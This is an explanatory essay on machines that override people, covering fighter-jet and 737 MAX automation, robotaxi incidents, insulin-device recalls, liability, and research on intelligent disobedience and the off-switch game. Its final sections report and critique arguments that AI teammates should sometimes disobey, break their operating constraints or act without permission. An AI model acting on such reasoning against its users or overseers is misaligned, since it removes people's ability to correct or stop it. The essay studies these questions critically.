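Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. According to US Air Force figures, such crashes caused about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent these crashes, and it entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

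Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It intervenes only about a second and a half before recovery would become impossible. At 500 knots the jet covers nearly 400 metres in that time. The system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and gives control back to the pilot, who can interrupt the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

The designers deliberately made the system act this late. They ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would have switched off a system that pulled them away from a pass they had under control. A pilot who intended to pull up would almost always have done so before the last second and a half.

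By mid-2019 the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven F-16s, and later counts are higher. One was a student who passed out during a turn over Arizona in 2016 while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

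### An aircraft system that killed 346 people

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. The company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In the version that entered service, it worked like this:

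1. MCAS read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from one sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.

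There was no limit on how many times MCAS could activate. On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

The pilots could overrule the system with two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. A different crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had used them to save the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. But Boeing had got the Federal Aviation Administration to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots learned of it only after the first crash. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the stabiliser's movement as a known kind of fault and respond within about four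 seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

The Ethiopian crew did know about MCAS and used the cut-out switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand against the force of the air. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA let it return to service in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and shuts down if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never so strongly that pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots now train for it in a simulator.

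### What makes an override acceptable

| Condition | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Only when a crash is about to become unavoidable | Any high reading in manual flight with the flaps up |
| Independent sensing | Checks the quality of its navigation data and stands down if it cannot rely on them | One sensor, with no comparison |
| Short duration | One brief recovery | Up to nine seconds at a time, without limit on repeats |
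| Disclosure | Pilots train with it | Absent from the pilots' manual |
| A way back | A switch on the stick | Cut-out switches, which crews had to think of in time |

MCAS failed on all five conditions at once, and Boeing's repair changed nearly everything together, so we cannot tell from either which condition matters most. But each failure played an identifiable part. If MCAS had compared two sensors, the false reading would probably not have moved the stabiliser. If the number of times it could activate had been limited, the Lion Air crew might have had to counter it only once.

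Using two independent sensors reduces the risk that a machine will act on a false reading. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. If two such sensors fail independently, both will do so on only one flight in ten billion. The real figure would be worse, because ice or a careless mechanic can affect both. When the two disagree, their readings alone don't reveal which is wrong, so the machine has to stop intervening. That suited MCAS, because aircraft seldom needed it. It would suit an emergency brake less well, because a brake that switches off whenever its camera and radar disagree would fail to stop for some pedestrians at night.

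A time limit has to apply to the machine's actions in total, not just to each one. The 737 MAX remained controllable after a single 2.5-degree movement of the stabiliser, but two in a row without a correction would move it 5 degrees.

Disclosure requires more than a paragraph in a manual, because a driver who has never felt automatic emergency braking may think the car has broken down, or try to override it. NHTSA requires a warning before the braking, which helps, but at high speed the driver may have little time to connect the warning with the braking.

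The human's means of retaking control must also work in the conditions where someone will need it. On Ethiopian 302, it worked at low speed but was useless at high speed. Nor should the machine have to wait for a human response before it helps, since the student pilot over Arizona was unconscious and could not have agreed to anything. Auto GCAS acts by default but yields to a deliberate command, so it protects an unconscious pilot and still lets a competent one override it.

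A robotaxi maker that removes the pedal could test its stop control in a similar way. It would put first-time passengers in the car without instructions, stage an emergency, and measure how long they take to find the control and how far the car travels after they press it. The maker would also have to state what the car does if its software classifies stopping as unsafe.

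## Monitoring, withdrawal of permission and liability

A maker can stage emergencies with a few dozen people before a machine goes on sale, but rare faults often appear only after thousands of people have used it. Whoever grants permission therefore needs to hear about harm after the machine is in use and be able to narrow or withdraw that permission.

### What companies must report

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must tell the FDA within 30 days about a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat could kill or seriously injure someone. The deadline is five working days when the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but patients do not.

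This leaves a gap for insulin pumps, which mostly fail at home. Someone who recovers from severe low blood sugar may assume she misjudged her lunch and never tell the pump's maker. FDA lists the failure to report malfunctions to the maker as one of the risks of automated dosing software. The agency's public database also doesn't show how many people used a device without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the reports alone.

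For cars, the main source is a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds the companies it names and covers crashes in which the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| Event | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
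| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Traffic violation or near miss without a crash | No report | No report |

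Before the amendment, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, and had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however small. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often took several days to follow up anyway, and that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash. For example, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later. The agency expects the changes to cut the companies' paperwork from about 31,000 hours a year to 19,000. But this direct contact is voluntary, and the companies that most need monitoring are the least likely to make it.

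Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the agency for no longer requiring reports of Level 2 crashes when the only reason for reporting would be that a vehicle was towed. Data on Level 2 crashes were already incomplete because most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner mentions it.

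NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes other limitations of the published reports. Companies don't have to supply their mileage, and they can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the crash description, and whether the car was inside its operating limits at the time. Anyone reviewing a permission would want to know the last of these, because a crash inside the limits casts doubt on the permission itself, while a crash outside them suggests that the car failed to comply with it.

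The order covers only crashes, which is its largest gap. It does not require a company to report that a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus or held up an ambulance unless the vehicle hit something. Zoox's exemption requires it to report traffic citations, but no such condition applies to Waymo.

### How Cruise lost its permits

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

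Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent concluded that the car had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, but had then classified its own collision with her as a side impact. The software responded by pulling over, whereas it would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact. A map error contributed by preventing the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane.

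By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met several government bodies that day, planning to show a 45-second video without commentary. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

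This account of Cruise's side comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the briefings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to government. Writing for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith points out that GM was also the firm's client and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

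Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse than the meetings. NHTSA had asked for details of what happened after the crash as well as before it, but the report Cruise filed on 3 October left out the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day, yet its second report, ten days after the crash, still omitted the dragging. The company later admitted providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

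The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its two main reasons were that the car's behaviour after the crash showed that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public operation, and that the company had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver. To get the permits back, the company had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies.

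Cruise then stopped its cars nationwide, recalled the software and lost its chief executive. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. The agency also required a plan for better crash reporting, as CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records* describes. Cruise had not restarted its driverless service when GM stopped funding it on 10 December 2024, as Mathews (2024) reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*.

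GM said it was leaving the robotaxi business because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). It had invested more than $10 billion since 2016, so the two fines came to about 0.02% of that. The suspension was a far more serious penalty because it kept the cars off the road while competitors expanded.

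### Waymo's school-bus fault

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. The company explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The feature caused no known problems until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stationary bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

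1. **Mid-September:** Waymo deployed the release widely.
2. **22 September:** a car passed a bus, in what Waymo later identified as the first known case.
3. **17 October:** NHTSA opened an investigation after an incident in Georgia.
4. **30 October:** Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule.
5. **5 to 17 November:** the correction reached all 3,067 affected vehicles.
6. **10 December:** Waymo filed the recall.

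Waymo's fleet kept running throughout. NHTSA said when it opened its investigation that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars may have driven up to 18 million miles on the faulty release before the last one received the correction. The agency had inferred from the same mileage that the Georgia incident was probably not the only one. Waymo counted 12 related citations and no collisions.

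Waymo finished the repair more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes an earlier recall in which the same thing happened. A recall of this kind puts the fault on the public record and lets the regulator check the remedy, but doesn't bring cars in for repair.

The remedy was incomplete. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school, but Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", a district spokesperson said in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The company believed its updated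 cars did better than human drivers around school buses.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also says that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November update had fixed one cause of Waymo cars passing school buses, but a remote assistant's wrong answer could still lead a car to pass one.

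In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo declared the remedy complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, in a statement reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close in the summer and violations lead to citations only if someone records them.

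### When to suspend and when to repair

The California DMV was right to suspend Cruise because it could not predict how the cars would behave after another collision and could not rely on the company to tell it. A patch could have stopped the cars from misclassifying that type of impact, but the DMV still would not have known what else Cruise had failed to disclose.

Waymo was in a better position in early November because it had found a specific cause, nobody had been hurt, and a correction was ready within a week of the decision to release it. Taking all its cars off the road would also have led to more injuries if, as the crash records suggest, they injure fewer people than human drivers do.

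Each new incident weakened the case for letting the cars run while Waymo worked on them, because the company had evidently not found every cause. But Waymo could have restricted the cars instead of suspending them. In 2026 it responded to two other faults by narrowing its operating limits until it had a permanent fix. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits after its software let cars drive into standing water. It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones at speed, according to a later NHTSA notice.

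Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction, covering a few hours on school days. Waymo could object that human drivers would have replaced some of its cars, and that five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January. To support that argument, it would need to show how often its cars and human drivers each pass a bus when they encounter one. Without those figures, Waymo should have accepted the restriction, because the possible death of a child outweighs a modest loss of service.

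State law also widened the gap between the outcomes beyond what the facts required. California's DMV could suspend the permits it had issued. Texas had passed its authorisation law only in 2025, and the school district had no power over the cars.

### When a sensor fault becomes a dosing fault

Faults in insulin systems have hurt many more people than either robotaxi case. The FDA put the three recalls below in class I, its most serious category, for products whose use could cause serious injury or death. The figures come from the FDA's notices.

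| Product | Fault | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 app for Android (Insulet, 2023) | Ignored a decimal point typed as the first character of a bolus, so 0.5 units entered as ".5" could become 5 | 2 adverse events, no deaths |
| t:connect app for iPhone (Tandem, 2024) | Crashed and restarted repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down | 224 injuries, no deaths |
| FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors (Abbott, 2025) | Some sensors gave falsely low readings for long periods | 736 serious injuries and 7 deaths worldwide by mid-November 2025 |

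Abbott traced the sensor fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about three million sensors in the United States. Fifty-seven of the serious injuries occurred there, but none of the seven deaths did. The counts include people who dose insulin by hand, and a report does not prove that the sensor caused the harm.

A person who doses by hand may notice that she feels well despite a low reading and prick her finger to check, but an automated system will already have acted on the reading. Some Control-IQ pumps can use the Libre 3 Plus, so suppose the sleeping woman's glucose is 160 mg/dL but her faulty sensor shows 65.

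1. Control-IQ predicts a glucose below 70 and stops her background insulin.
2. She normally needs 0.8 units an hour, so after six hours she has missed 4.8 units.
3. Each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, so the missing insulin will eventually leave her about 240 mg/dL higher, at roughly 400.
4. If the low-glucose alarm wakes her and she eats sugar, her glucose rises further.

By then she could be developing ketoacidosis, while the pump still shows a low reading. A sensor that reads too high causes harm faster. If her glucose is a steady 110 by day and the sensor shows 220, the 60% rule gives a correction of 1.32 units. That would lower her glucose to a dangerous level of about 44.

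FDA's special controls require the dosing program to keep operating safely when it receives data outside specified bounds, but 65 and 220 are both ordinary glucose values. The event log would show a correct calculation from a wrong number, so an investigator would also need a blood test from the same time to find the fault. Like the original MCAS, the system relies on one sensor. Few patients would want to wear and pay for a second, which makes prompt reporting by the sensor's maker more important.

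The t:connect recall shows a less obvious way that software can cause harm. The app drained the pump's battery, which stopped insulin delivery, even though the app did not calculate doses.

### Changing a machine after approval

Software makers can correct faults quickly, but every correction changes the machine that the regulator assessed. The maker of a cleared device must normally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device.

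According to the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, a plan has three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the results a new version must achieve. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the changes might affect one another. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without asking again.

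Suppose a company wants to retrain the part of an insulin program that predicts glucose. Its plan might require the new version to predict at least as accurately as the old one in every age group, and to cause no more episodes of low glucose in simulations. A version that passed could go to patients straight away. The company would need a new submission to offer the system to pregnant women for the first time, because the plan covers changes to the device but generally not new uses.

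Such a plan can only require tests that somebody thought of in advance. Waymo's August release shows why this is a weakness, although no such plan applied to it. The release changed how the software predicted other road users, and the harm came from the change's effect on a separate courtesy feature. A plan that tested only the accuracy of the predictions would probably have allowed the release.

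In the United States, driverless-car companies decide for themselves how much to test an update and how many cars receive it first. Countries that approve vehicles before sale have more control. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to have an audited process for managing software updates and to go back to the approval authority if an update affects what the authority approved.

A regulator that allows rapid updates can still require a company to release each version to a small part of its fleet first and to keep the old version ready to reinstall. Waymo's correction took 12 days to reach every car. If the August release had spread as gradually, and someone had checked every encounter with a school bus, the company might have found the fault while only a few cars had it.

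### Who answers for harm

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for what. If a car drives itself but may hand back control, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light. She must still keep the car insured and make sure that children wear seat belts.

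She loses her immunity and becomes responsible for the driving again if the car asks her to take over and she does not respond within the time allowed. Her protection therefore depends on how long that period is, and the slowest drivers in the takeover experiments would be the least protected.

The company that obtained the authorisation must ensure that the car still meets the Act's test of driving safely and legally. If it does not, officials can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A company that made the same omissions as Cruise could be prosecuted under these provisions, which remain untested because the full scheme is not yet in operation.

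Under an older British law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove which piece of software failed, which most people would not have the means to do.

In California, police long had no way to ticket a car without a driver. Officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and had to let it go. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice is not itself a fine, but it may matter more than one because it gives the DMV, which can suspend the company's permit, a record of violations that caused no crash.

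With Level 2 driver assistance, the driver is responsible for watching the road, but a jury can still find the manufacturer partly at fault for a crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for a 2019 crash and the driver 67%. The car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when it killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

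The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million to punish Tesla, bringing its total to roughly $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict does not mean that manufacturers will usually lose. In 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. Other cases never reach a verdict. Tesla had settled a lawsuit over its Full Self-Driving system by July 2026, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

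A surgeon who uses a robot still owes the patient the care that a competent surgeon would provide. She may be liable if she approves a bad plan, operates without enough training or fails to stop an obvious error. The hospital may be liable for poor training or maintenance, and the maker for a defective robot or an inadequate warning. In 2017, in a case about a prostate operation performed with a da Vinci robot, the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

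Robots that cut by themselves have produced little case law. Germany's highest civil court considered a case involving one, ROBODOC, in 2006. The patient had suffered nerve damage after the robot, a forerunner of TSolution One, milled her thigh bone. The court held that doctors using a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. Her claim failed because nerve damage was a known risk and her doctors had warned her about it.

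The regulatory route can also affect what claims an injured American patient can bring. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices with FDA premarket approval, reasoning that juries should not impose requirements different from the agency's. Manufacturers of devices cleared through the less strict 510(k) route generally lack this protection. A patient hurt by an insulin pump system with premarket approval may therefore have fewer ways to sue than one hurt by a bone-milling robot cleared through 510(k).

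### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on a person who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

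The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and the safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the car in the Austin incident had hit a child, the obvious person to blame would have been the assistant in Michigan who typed "No". But Waymo chose the question, the camera view, the training and the workload, and it let a single answer send the car past a bus that the car had already stopped for.

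Defenders of individual liability reply that the nearest human sometimes does have control. The driver in the Miami case chose to reach for his phone, and the Tempe operator chose to look at hers. If the law excused them because a machine was involved, other drivers would have less reason to pay attention. Courts can also divide the blame, as the Miami jury did.

The reply is convincing when the driver could have prevented the crash by doing what she had agreed to do. It is much weaker when the arrangement makes failure likely, because the threat of punishment cannot keep someone alert through hundreds of uneventful trips or give a remote assistant a better view of the road. A court or regulator should therefore ask whether the person had the information, time and means to prevent the harm. If the company's tests show that many ordinary users would have failed in the same position, the company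 bears most of the responsibility.

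## The argument over AI teammates that may override instructions

A blind woman waits at a kerb with her guide dog. She hears no traffic and gives the command "hop up", which tells a stopped dog to move on. A quiet electric car is approaching, so the dog stays where it is. She repeats the command, but the dog does not move until the car has passed.

Trainers teach guide dogs to do this. If the dog had obeyed and the car had hit her, nobody could fairly have blamed the woman, because she had no way of knowing about the car. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot with the same ability, partly because a trained dog costs over $50,000 and only about 2% of blind people work with one. In 2025 Mirsky extended the idea to AI teammates in general. In outline, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

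1. A good teammate serves the person's goal, and an instruction is only a means to that goal.
2. Instructions sometimes defeat the goal, because people make mistakes or lack information.
3. The machine sometimes has better information or judgement than the person.
4. Therefore the machine should sometimes disobey.

The premises are easy to accept for a guide dog at the kerb, but they do not support the conclusion well enough. A machine that sometimes knows better than the person instructing it can make little use of that if it cannot tell when it does. When it does know better, it could also say so. A guide dog can only warn its handler of an oncoming car by refusing to move. Because a robot can explain the danger, the guide dog is a less helpful precedent than it looks.

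### Five steps at the kerb

Mirsky and Stone divide intelligent disobedience into five steps. Suppose a robot has replaced the dog, and the woman wants to reach a pharmacy across the road.

1. Standing goals: the robot's designers have given it lasting objectives, above all to keep her safe.
2. Current instruction: she says "hop up", and the robot works out that she wants to get to the pharmacy.
3. Inferred plan: there are two crossings nearby, and the robot infers from the way she is facing that she means to use the nearer one.
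4. Consistency check: it compares her plan with its standing goals and finds that stepping out now would put her in front of the car.
5. Mediation: it waits for the car to pass, or leads her to the other crossing.

Disobedience is meant to be rare. If an instruction seems to conflict with the person's own goal, the robot should first explain the problem or ask her to clarify. Mirsky and Stone would grade a robot partly on the share of conflicts it resolves without disobeying.

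The second and third steps hardly matter when a car is about to hit the handler, since the robot should stop her wherever she is going. Mirsky and Stone do not count a smart wheelchair that avoids walls as intelligently disobedient, because it does not need to understand its user's goal. By that standard, an automatic emergency brake does not qualify either. The second and third steps become important when the danger is further off. In one of Mirsky's examples, the handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing she cannot safely use, so the robot immediately proposes another route. The robot is also most likely to be wrong in such cases, because the handler may be planning to meet a friend before she reaches the crossing.

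The robot's standing goals reflect its designers' idea of safety, which may not match its handler's priorities. If her son has fallen on the far side of the road, she may knowingly accept a risk that the robot will not let her take. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge that respecting a person's autonomy can conflict with intelligent disobedience, and say that designers who let a robot override its handler become accountable for the consequences.

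### Levels of disobedience

Mirsky grades disobedience on a scale modelled on the driving levels.

| Level | What disobedience means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing intentional | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty |
| 1 | The machine helps without waiting for a request | A grammar checker corrects a serious error in a legal document |
| 2 | It ignores an instruction | A robotic vacuum cleaner refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path |
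| 3 | It takes control from the person for a limited time | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | It breaks the constraints on its own operation | A car exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis |
| 5 | It rejects its mission | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its mission |

Some of Mirsky's examples do not fit neatly into the levels in the table. The definition of level 1 lets the user decide whether to accept a correction, but the grammar checker in the example makes its correction after the user has dismissed it. Mirsky places OpenAI's effort to make ChatGPT less sycophantic at level 2, on the grounds that the model then ignores an implicit request for agreement. But a user who receives an honest answer can still do as she likes, unlike someone whose vacuum cleaner has stopped.

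Level 4 should worry regulators most because it lets a machine break constraints, including operating limits, which are often the main reason to believe the machine is safe to use.

Mirsky proposes three safeguards. Research should start with machines whose goals match those of their human teammates, such as guide robots, before moving to harder settings such as law enforcement. Designers should clearly define the limits within which a machine may act by itself. They should also keep ultimate control, for example by choosing the threshold at which a surgical robot acts in an emergency.

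The starting assumption is that the robot and its handler have matching goals, which isn't true if the robot has misunderstood what its handler wants. Defined boundaries are hard to reconcile with level 4, where disobeying means crossing them. Giving the designers ultimate control is little help to a surgeon whose robot has just paused her stitching. She needs her own way to overrule it, like the switch on a fighter pilot's stick.

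### Robots that say no

Well before Mirsky's paper, researchers had built robots that reject commands. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz describe theirs in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American, 2017). Before obeying, the robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to, and can do it now. It then checks whether its role obliges it to obey the person giving the command, and whether the action would break a rule or cause needless damage.

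The check on roles is meant for cases where, for example, an elderly woman dozes off on a park bench beside her care robot and a prankster tells the robot to go and buy him a pizza. A robot that obeys every human would go, leaving her unattended.

In a test on a tabletop, the robot refused to walk forward because its sensors found no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, it walked off the edge into his arms. A robot should change its response when given a good reason, but this one could not check the promise, and Briggs and Scheutz point out that a malicious person could have let it fall.

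They also tested how people respond when a robot objects. Participants were asked to order a small humanoid robot to knock down three towers of cans, including one it had just built and said it was proud of. In one group, the robot obeyed at once, and every participant had it knock down the tower it had built. In the other, it objected to the first three commands to knock down that tower, making sobbing noises at the third, and obeyed the fourth. In this group, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing.

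With only 23 people, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to 70%, though even a third would be a large effect. Only a pile of cans was at stake, so the robot's protests gave participants no information about danger. A machine's objection can therefore change people's minds whether or not it has merit. That influence is useful when a robot has detected a car, but a company could also use it to sell things through a robot its customers have grown fond of, a risk that Briggs and Scheutz raise themselves.

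In 2018, Alexandra Coman and David Aha proposed a category called "AI rebel agents". *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) compares it with the paper's own, narrower category, intelligent disobedience. Rebel agents also include machines that disobey because they misunderstood a command or are pursuing their own goals. The person may not be able to tell the difference, because a robot that stops after mishearing her looks the same as one that stops because it detected a car. Coman and Aha also include a stage after the rebellion, missing from the five-step model, in which the robot could explain what it did and why.

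### The off-switch game

A machine that may refuse commands might also refuse the command to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine designed to benefit a person would have reason to leave its off switch working. The robot in the game can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

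Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

1. Acting at once yields (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 7 on average.
2. If she is a perfect judge, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting then yields (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9.
3. If she errs 30% of the time in either case, waiting yields (0.9 × 0.7 × 10) + (0.1 × 0.3 × −20) = 5.7.
4. For any error rate e, waiting yields 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. This equals 7 when e is 2/11, or about 18%.

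The robot should therefore wait for her decision if she errs less than about 18% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

The kind of error matters as much as the rate. In the third calculation, wrongly stopping good actions lowers the value of waiting by 2.7, while wrongly allowing bad ones lowers it by only 0.6. If the person missed 30% of the bad actions but never stopped a good one, waiting would be worth 8.4, well above 7. Anyone who claims that a machine should bypass its operator because she is unreliable should have to report both how often she stops good actions and how often she allows bad ones.

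The game also leaves out the time and annoyance of answering questions. If each question subtracts 1 point for these, the break-even error rate falls to 1/11, or about 9%. If it subtracts 2 points, asking her is not worthwhile even if her judgment is perfect.

The robot has a reason to wait for the person's decision because it is uncertain what the action is worth. If it were certain, it would learn nothing new from her decision, and any chance that she would err would be a reason to bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

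### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, which brings the game closer to the guide dog's position. In its example, an AI assistant has code that deletes a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

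| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The user therefore does better with an assistant that sometimes acts without her permission, even though she makes no mistakes.

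But suppose the assistant can tell her which code it has. She then approves only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, the best result of all. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision with no loss. So if the machine knows something the human doesn't, that is first a reason to share it. Sharing only part of it is less dependable, because they also found cases where limited communication makes it optimal for the machine to defer less often.

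### What obedience costs

A machine can also outperform its user without knowing more about the world than she does, by learning what she usually wants. Suppose a woman orders decaffeinated coffee every evening, and one evening presses the button next to her usual one. Her past orders are better evidence of what she wants than that single press.

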